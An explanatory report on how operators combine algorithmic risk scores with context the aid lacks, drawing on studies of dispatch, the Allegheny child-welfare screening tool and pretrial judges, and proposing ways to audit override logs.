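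A real model may have too many features to list, so someone must choose which to show. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that selects a few facts about each case for a person to consider. A sophisticated person takes into account how the facts were selected, while a naive one considers only the facts themselves. Suppose the dispatch software always highlights the three most worrying inputs. If all three are only mildly bad, every other input must be less worrying. A naive dispatcher sees three warnings and overestimates the risk. She also learns nothing about the crew, because the software can only highlight facts it has.

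Two experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology showed people information about the situation behind the AI's advice. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022), 90 people played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They decided whether to land a probe on a planned path, saw the opinion of an AI that the researchers had scripted, and then decided again.

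One set of participants saw nothing about conditions on the planet. A second set saw three screens showing satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and a third saw the same screens and answered questions about them. Half of each set only looked at six charts of the planned landing, and the other half also had to mark each chart good, bad or maybe. This made six groups of about 15 people.

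Before seeing the AI's opinion, people without the screens gave the same answer as the AI roughly 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for people who had them. Afterwards, agreement was about 90% with or without the screens. People without the screens had therefore changed their answers more often, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as overreliance. But the AI was right every time, so every switch towards its answer was a correction. The experiment shows that context helped people reach the right answer by themselves, but it did not test whether context would help them resist wrong advice.

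On the NASA-TLX, people with the screens reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had done better. Marking the charts tended to make the task more demanding and more frustrating, with no significant benefit. The researchers also measured trust after the task but didn't report the results.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, used the same task with an AI that was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Their 180 participants had the context screens, a one-sentence explanation of the AI's advice, both, or neither. The results were:

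| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | About 70% with neither and 80% with any of the others, with no significant difference between context and explanations |
| Agreement with the AI | No significant difference overall; when the AI was wrong, agreement fell towards 40% with context or explanations |
| Changing an answer to match the AI | Slightly more common with an explanation alone than with context |
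| Trust in the AI's capability | Close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3, with no significant difference |
| NASA-TLX | Mental demand was higher with context or explanations than with neither; frustration barely changed |

Context therefore did about as well as explanations. Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that context made people less inclined to overrely on the AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their test compared all four groups at once, so it can't establish that context and explanations differ. The published test statistic also gives a p-value of about 0.02, whereas the paper reports one below 0.0001.

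The comparison has several other weaknesses. The group with neither and the group with context alone came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not assign everyone at random at the same time. People with the context screens also got extra correct advice, because they learned whether the AI considered conditions safe and that verdict was always right. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, a clue that real explanations may not provide.

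These screens showed only facts the AI already used. From a similar display, the dispatcher might learn that the score is poor in freezing rain, but she would learn nothing about the foreman. The display helps more when the operator doesn't know that the aid already uses a fact, as with the judge who counts a criminal record twice.

### Showing how uncertain the aid is

An operator who sees that the aid's answer is uncertain has a reason to rely more on her own judgement. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 201 people who identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants chose from six labels, rated their confidence, saw the AI's ranking of the labels, and then answered again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, shown as a percentage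 and a coloured bar.

Participants were right 52% of the time with the AI's ranking alone and 57% of the time with the percentages. Their average confidence was nearly the same in both cases (56% and 58%), so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. The improvement was clear for plants, which people found harder, but not for animals. Even with the percentages, participants did slightly worse than if they had always picked the AI's first choice, which was right 59% of the time.

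The researchers also asked people how well they could identify plants and animals. People who claimed to know more were more confident when they didn't see the percentages, but confidence barely depended on claimed knowledge when they did. For animals, the percentages made people who said they knew little more confident and people who said they knew a lot less confident. Subramanian and colleagues consider this an improvement, because claimed knowledge was a poor guide to accuracy.

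The same effect could do harm when the operator knows something the aid does not. Participants in the photograph task saw the same picture as the AI and had no extra information. A dispatcher who knows that the foreman is exhausted should not become less sure of it because the score comes with a narrow margin of error.

For five of the 32 photographs, the right label was not among the AI's five suggestions. The researchers added it as a sixth option, with a probability below 1%, so anyone who followed the percentages would have ruled it out. The display could help people choose among the AI's suggestions, but it did not show when all five were wrong.

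An aid that omits a factor has the same problem, and the earlier figures for fatigue show why. Among jobs with a 10% score, about 8% go wrong with rested crews and 25% with exhausted ones. Suppose the company has records of 10,000 such jobs, of which 1,000 went wrong. The usual 95% interval for the risk is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000) = 9.4% to 10.6%

The interval contains neither 8% nor 25%. It measures how precisely the company knows the average risk, and more records would only make it narrower. The 10% reflects uncertainty about whether a job will go wrong, but it is the same for both crews.

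*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) calls such cases algorithmically indistinguishable, meaning they "look the same" to the model even if an expert can tell them apart. If two jobs have identical inputs, the model must give them the same score and the same margin of error, even if the foremen sound different. The margin will widen for an exhausted crew only if exhaustion tends to coincide with an input the model uses, such as an unusually long run of night jobs.

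This is a problem for schemes that use the AI's confidence to decide which cases a person sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, finds that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. It also finds that people give the AI too little weight mainly because they overrate their own information. Automating the confident cases may suit fact-checking, but a company that automated every job with a confident low score would send out the exhausted crew without a dispatcher calling the foreman.

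Uncertainty displays make more sense when the aid has the relevant information but doesn't account for its uncertainty, as with the flight planner's weather forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a storm will move over the line. The job's risk is 24% if it does and 4% if it doesn't, which averages to 10%. With a display of "4%, or 24% if the storm moves", the dispatcher can see that the risk depends on the storm, which a score of "10%" doesn't show. A display like that might have helped the pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment did not include one.

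### Letting the operator change the aid

Operators can also add their knowledge to the aid. Weasel, the military planning program, had three rules about enemy behaviour that analysts could switch on or off, such as one about whether the enemy would cover every approach. After changing a rule, an analyst could ask for a new list of possible enemy plans and see what difference it made. Hayes and colleagues included the switches because they had seen even expert analysts cling to assumptions after the situation changed. Analysts could see other rules, such as which kind of unit must lead, but could not change them.

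Their experiment did not test the switches. Participants saw finished lists of plans and a page describing the locked rules. One of the adjustable rules concerned covering every approach, and the flawed list lacked those plans. Testing the switches could have shown whether people who could change that rule were more likely to notice the gap. Hayes and colleagues left open whether more switches would help or burden users, and warned that people might change an important rule by accident.

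Switches work when the designers anticipated the assumption. For a soft factor, the operator has to give the aid a judgement, and the kind of judgement matters. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for their own forecast, which the algorithm then used as an input, with asking them how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they had. They proved in a simplified model that asking for the adjustment gives better predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers supported this.

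A full forecast includes the person's mistakes about facts that the algorithm already handles well, whereas an adjustment leaves them out. However, both include her mistakes about the private facts. A simple version of the argument shows how much this matters. Suppose private facts typically move a shop's sales by s units and the manager's input contains random error of typical size n. If the algorithm gives her input the best possible weight, the remaining error is:

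√(s² × n² / (s² + n²))

Let s be 10, so the algorithm alone has a typical error of 10. Suppose the manager's mistakes about public facts, such as last week's sales, are also typically 10 units. The remaining error is then:

| Her typical error about private facts | If she gives a full forecast | If she gives only an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

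The better question removes all the remaining error if the operator judges the private information perfectly, but the choice of question hardly matters if she judges it badly, because her input then adds little either way. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong likewise found that the advantage shrinks as people make more random errors about private information. Such errors are most likely with soft factors.

Inconsistent ratings could stop the dispatcher's software from catching the critical case. Exhausted crews worked on 30% of the jobs that went wrong and 10% of those that went well, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose dispatchers label 80% of exhausted crews "exhausted", but also 10% of rested ones. The label appears on 31% of the jobs that went wrong and 17% of those that went well, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. A model that used the label correctly would raise a 10% score to about 17%, still below the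 20% limit. A dispatcher who was certain about tonight's foreman would still have to override the software.

She would also need to know that the software had already used her rating. If she sees 17% and raises it again because the foreman is exhausted, she counts his condition twice. Listing what the score includes is therefore even more important when the software collects a soft factor.

Turning an impression into a rating can also change the impression. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which asking people to spell out their criteria pushed them towards ones that were easier to describe but less reliable. A dispatcher who has to fill in a fatigue box might rely more on hours on shift, which the company could have logged without her, and less on how the foreman sounds.

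Subjective ratings can also bias the score. Holstein and colleagues warn that a doctor may read a patient's emotional state less accurately when the two come from different backgrounds, and that drawing attention to these factors could make existing biases worse. A dispatcher might likewise mistake an unfamiliar accent for vagueness and overestimate how often some crews are tired. Once those ratings are in the model, they look like objective measurements to anyone who reads the score. The company could have two dispatchers rate recordings of the same calls, then check whether they agree and whether they disagree more about some crews than others.

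Alur and colleagues offer a way to test whether operators' judgements are worth collecting. Their framework takes cases that the model's inputs do not distinguish and tests whether the expert's judgement still helps predict the outcome. Suppose that among 200 jobs with the same inputs, dispatchers worried about 40 but let all 200 go ahead. If ten of those 40 went wrong and only ten of the other 160 did, the dispatchers' worries contained information that the model lacked. If the rates were about equal, collecting the ratings would add work but little information. In practice, dispatchers will have cancelled some of the jobs that worried them most, so the selective labels problem limits this test too.

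The software can reduce the extra work by asking only when the answer could change the decision. If exhaustion triples the odds of an accident, it can push a job over the 20% limit only when the score is at least 7.7%. Learning that the crew is rested multiplies the odds by about 0.78, which can bring a job back under the limit only when the score is below about 24%. On these figures, the software could ask about the crew only when the score is between 8% and 24%. The range would need to be wider if some crews are in a far worse state than the average exhausted crew.

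A chatbot has no score to trigger such a question, and it depends on the user for nearly all its information about the situation. It could ask for the facts that would most change its answer, which users in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out of their first message. The trial did not compare chatbots that asked more questions with ones that asked fewer.

### Which remedy suits which omission

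The evidence favours different remedies for different gaps, and most of the support is weak:

| What is missing | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A soft factor that only the operator perceives | List what the score includes, name the missing factor at each decision, and have the operator adjust the score only for that factor | Moderate for online forecasting, where lists cut error by 25% and adjusting only for private information cut it by 34%; weak for soft factors, and reminders alone brought no clear gain in accuracy |
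| A recorded fact that the model does not use | Add it to the model | Good where the fact is informative, as in Holstein and colleagues' house-price model; effect on operators untested |
| The uncertainty of an input, such as a forecast | Show the risk under each likely version of the input | Weak: Subramanian and colleagues found a modest gain from showing uncertainty, but in a different kind of task |
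| The right outcome, when the model predicts a stand-in such as cost | Change what the model predicts, and until then state what the score measures | Weak: no experiment compares these remedies |
| The operator's knowledge of what the aid has used | Show the features and their values | Weak: Srivastava and Feigh found better decisions with shared context, but did not test double counting |
| An assumption that fits the case | Let the operator change the assumption and run the aid again | Weak: Hayes and colleagues built this into Weasel but did not test it |
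| A fact the user has not typed into a chatbot | Have the chatbot ask for it | Weak: incomplete messages are common, but the remedy is untested |

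## Checking overrides once the aid is in use

After a year with the risk score, the electricity company will have a log of several hundred overrides. Some will be from nights when a dispatcher held back an exhausted crew, and others from nights when she misread a foreman's accent or was just in a cautious mood. An audit has to work out whether the overrides used real context that the aid lacks, or added noise and bias.

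The override rate doesn't show whether operators are correcting for context the aid omits. A dispatcher who overrides 5% of the scores might be overriding exactly those for exhausted crews, or she might be choosing jobs at random. The fullest workplace evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline and criminal courts, and the findings conflict.

### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers the facts and runs the tool. A supervisor then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a caseworker to investigate the family.

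Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the original version worked. One model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Another estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The tool turned both into scores from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons.

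The models used county records, such as criminal history and earlier reports. They had no information about how the caller sounded, why they called or exactly what had happened that day.

### When the score was wrong

For more than a year, a fault in the database queries wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most matched or nearly matched, but some of the scores workers had seen were badly off. This let the researchers use 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction to check whether workers had followed the wrong scores.

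| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory, but only because of the fault | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

If workers had followed the score blindly, the rates within each pair would have been equal. The investigations also support the workers' judgement. Among reports that workers screened in with a shown score of 11–15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly.

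The errors workers caught were mostly scores that were too low. Below the highest scores, they screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones.

Among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. It isn't clear why it rose so much if the displayed score made so little difference. Workers may have learned from the tool which histories to worry about, or something else may have changed in 2016, though the researchers found no sign of a change in policy or in the calls.

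The study is strong evidence that trained staff can catch a faulty score, but weaker evidence that they use soft factors well. The fault removed recorded facts from the score, and workers could still look up the correct records. They could have produced much of this pattern by reading a family's file and ignoring the caller's voice.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova think access to the records helped, as did experience, since many workers had learned to screen calls before the score was introduced. They left open whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the same hotline, found that senior screeners screened in reports at higher rates. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of seniors who had worked without the tool. These findings don't prove that newer workers miss more errors,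 but a good audit result from 2017 may not hold after half the staff have left.

### What the screeners knew and what they misunderstood

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They studied a small group in one office and saw only seven calls that led a screener to run the tool, but their visits show what kind of context workers use.

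In one case, a high score seemed to come from a father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the family, but the score was low and the tool had no information about the visit. Screeners also looked for what they called "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each new report can raise the score, but a screener who has spoken to both parents may see a custody dispute.

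The same workers had mistaken beliefs about the tool. Several thought a larger family always meant a higher score, but having more children lowered it. Some thought the tool still used public welfare records, but it had stopped using them in 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to a report and watched the score go up.

A screener who wrongly believes the score ignores the allegation may count it twice by adding its full weight to a score that already accounts for it in broad categories such as "neglect".

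The county had told workers little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented anyway, and some ran the tool without a family member, then again with that person included, to see what changed.

### A smaller racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed the tool would have screened in every child who scored 15 or more.

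| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Workers cut the tool's gap by more than half, and they also narrowed it at other cut-off scores. The drop from the actual earlier gap was much smaller, from 11.3 points to 9, and it happened because the rate rose more for white children than for Black children.

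Workers said the difference came from looking at each case as a whole and discounting scores they thought reflected a family's contact with public services. Some also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. In one case the researchers observed, a child was already in custody and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because investigating the home would achieve nothing.

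The smaller gap does not by itself show that workers used context well, because random overrides would also have reduced it. Workers disagreed with the tool's hypothetical decision for about 36% of children. If they had reversed its decision for a random 36%, the gap would have been:

20 × (1 − 2 × 0.36) = 5.6 percentage points

That is smaller than the gap they achieved. An audit has to look at what happened to the children afterwards to tell judgement from chance.

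Cheng and colleagues report that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on more accurately than the workers did. But the workers were trying to decide whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool was predicting events over two years. A screener who sends help for an urgent problem may have made the right decision and still be counted as wrong if no removal or new report follows.

### The tool since then

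The county changed the tool in November 2018, dropping public welfare records, adding birth records and taking some account of the type of allegation. The new version was still in use in April 2024, when the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) described screeners generating a score once a report was complete.

Later evaluations are fairly favourable. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, found that the first version of the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared changes over time between groups and concluded that the tool had reduced racial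 disparities in screening. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, researchers estimated that the tool cut the gap in removals among investigated reports from 4.3% to 1.2%.

These findings are not fully independent, because the county runs the tool and Vaithianathan works at Auckland University of Technology, which supplied the team that built it. More importantly for an audit, the findings concern the effect of introducing the tool, and a county could get good results from the tool and workers together even if many overrides were poor.

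### Judges who override

Evidence from courts is less encouraging about overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) of 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges received cases at random, so differences in their results were unlikely to come from differences in their defendants. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

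To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant had an out-of-state address. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions. Adding these facts made its predictions more accurate for the better judges and less accurate for the others. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict whether a defendant would misbehave.

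Both groups could therefore see facts beyond the algorithm's inputs, but the better judges seem to have picked out the useful ones. The sample is small, and this explanation is only suggestive. If dispatchers differ in the same way, an average could hide the difference between a few whose overrides prevent accidents and others who hold back crews for irrelevant reasons.

An older study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also suggests that judges' decisions are noisy. They trained a model to copy judges' release decisions from the recorded facts, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges. The model keeps a judge's usual response to the record but drops whatever else varies from case to case, including useful context and passing moods. Since dropping both improved results, the moods and other noise apparently did more harm than the context did good.

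The researchers in that study built their own algorithm, and simpler tools in actual use may be easier to beat. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, computes a risk score from nine factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that its recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and that it recommended cash bail unnecessarily. In the first randomised field trial of the tool, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Judges with the tool made about as many errors as judges without it.

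Overrides can also be biased. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that when Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In Allegheny County, overrides narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Whether human discretion makes decisions fairer seems to vary, so each workplace has to check its own overrides.

### Testing the log for added information

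The electricity company could run a simple version of Alur and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, using pairs of jobs that look the same to the model:

1. Before the score appears, the dispatcher records whether anything about the job worries her.
2. An analyst pairs each job that worried her with one that didn't, choosing jobs with the same weather, equipment, inspection record and shift.
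3. Once both jobs are finished, the analyst sets aside the pairs in which both went well or both went wrong.
4. In the remaining pairs, the analyst counts how often the job that worried her was the one that went wrong.

If her worries are noise, the worrying job should be the one that went wrong in about half of the pairs where only one did. Suppose the company has 100 pairs, all with a score of about 10%. Both jobs went well in 72 pairs and both went wrong in four. In the other 24, the worrying job went wrong 20 times and its partner four times. Tossing a fair coin 24 times would give a split at least that uneven only about once in 650 attempts, so her worries almost certainly contained information. Overall, 24% of the worrying jobs went wrong, compared with 8% of the others.

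Two jobs can have the same score for different reasons, such as a storm on one and an old transformer on the other. If the analyst matches jobs only on the score, the dispatcher may outperform the aid simply by knowing that it underrates old transformers. The company could fix that error by retraining the model. Matching on all the inputs is a stricter test, because any model using only those inputs would give both jobs the same score.

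The hotline study compared reports with similar displayed scores, so it could show that workers contributed information missing from a faulty score, but not whether that information was also missing from the county's records.

With hundreds of inputs, exact matches become rare and the analyst has to accept close ones. A loose match can make a dispatcher's judgment look better than it is. If the jobs that worried her had slightly older equipment than the jobs they were matched with, they might have gone wrong more often for that reason alone.

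The company may also want to test each dispatcher separately, given how much the judges differed. It should expect some to pass by chance. If 20 dispatchers all had worthless hunches, one would on average pass a test with a 5% significance level. A second year of data would show whether a dispatcher who passed was just lucky. Running the test separately for different types of crew would help to detect bias, for instance if worries about local crews predicted accidents but worries about crews from elsewhere did not.

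### Working out what the information is worth

A dispatcher's worries can predict accidents, but too weakly to change any decision. A value-of-information calculation measures how much adding her judgement to the score would improve the best possible decisions. It uses the same kind of ideal decision maker as Guo and colleagues' measures of reliance.

Take 1,000 jobs with a 10% score, and suppose the dispatcher worries about 125 of them. At the rates above, 30 of those 125 would go wrong, along with 70 of the other 875. Count a needless cancellation as a loss of 1 and an accident as a loss of 4, in line with the company's 20% threshold:

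| Policy | Accidents | Needless cancellations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every job | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Cancel the 125 worrying jobs | 70 | 95 | 375 |
| Cancel those and 50 others on a whim | 66 | 141 | 405 |

Canceling the jobs that worried her improves the result by 25 units, the difference between 400 and 375. This modest benefit disappears if she also cancels 50 jobs that didn't worry her. The result in the last row is slightly worse than with no overrides, although most of her overrides used real information.

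If only 18% of the worrying jobs went wrong, the dispatcher's worries would still carry real information, but their value at this score would be zero because sending those jobs would still be better than cancelling them. The same worries might be valuable for jobs with a 15% score, which are closer to the threshold. An analyst should therefore calculate the value across the full range of scores before concluding that a dispatcher's judgement is useless.

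### Jobs that never went ahead

Both calculations assume that the company knows how every job turned out, but it can't know this for the jobs a dispatcher held back. This selective labels problem affects the audit most where her judgement was strongest, because the jobs she sent despite her worries are probably the ones that worried her least. The company can't ethically collect the missing outcomes by sending out exhausted crews.

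Randomly assigned cases offer a partial solution, which researchers have used to study judges. Suppose the company gives two dispatchers 1,000 similar jobs each. The lenient one sends 900, of which 81 go wrong. The strict one sends 800, of which 41 go wrong. The strict dispatcher's extra 100 cancellations therefore seem to have prevented 40 accidents:

(81 − 41) / (900 − 800) = 40%

That is well above the 20% threshold, so the extra cancellations were worthwhile. If she had chosen them at random, 72 of her 800 jobs would have gone wrong, and the same calculation would give 9%.

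The method assumes that the strict dispatcher would also hold every job that the lenient one holds. It also needs truly random assignment, which is unusual. In their work on expert consistency, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline workers on night or weekend shifts may get quite different calls from their colleagues. If every dispatcher always holds a certain kind of job, comparing dispatchers can't show what would have happened if those jobs had not been held.

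For those jobs, the company could at least check whether several dispatchers would independently make the same decision. Agreement suggests that they are responding to something about the job rather than to their own moods, though they may still be wrong because they share a mistaken belief.

Hotline outcomes raise another difficulty because the decision can change them. A caseworker's visit may make a child safer, or it may lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy using the outcomes that followed the actual decisions, and acknowledge that this may distort their estimate of the tool's accuracy on its own.

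### Reasons on record and pressure to agree

The reasons operators give can help an auditor find out what context they notice, but can't replace these checks because they are poor evidence of what drove a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another study they cite, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

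The workers' explanation for the smaller racial gap has the same weakness. In interviews in July 2021, Cheng and colleagues showed them statistics on decisions from 2016 to 2018 and asked what they thought. The workers may well have been right, but they were explaining a result they had just seen. A brief note written before the score appears would be better evidence than a paragraph written afterward to justify an override.

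Pressure from managers can distort the override log. At the Allegheny hotline, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they knew of no official limit but felt that in some months they had crossed an unspoken one. Some admitted to agreeing with a score against their own judgement.

Overriding a mandatory screen-in also took more work than accepting it, because workers had to write out their reasons. The designers intended this to make people reflect, but workers found it tedious. Some stopped giving feedback after receiving replies they considered dismissive or even hostile.

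When workers don't feel free to override the aid, the override log will understate how often they disagree with it. A larger share of the overrides will also be correct, because workers will save them for the cases they feel surest about. A manager who saw that nearly all the overrides were correct might conclude that the system was working well, when workers were making too few.

Some disagreement may never appear in the log. One hotline worker was reluctant to record too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. If leaving out allegations lowers the score to where the worker wants it, the record will show agreement with the tool. An auditor would have to compare the entries with recordings or notes of the original calls to find the disagreement.

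The electricity company could reduce these distortions by keeping the audit separate from performance reviews, and by asking for a one-line reason whether or not the dispatcher follows the score. It should also tell dispatchers what happened because of their comments. If a manager wants to question a dispatcher about her overrides, he should also ask about the times she followed the score, starting with the nights when she recorded a worry about the crew but sent them out anyway.
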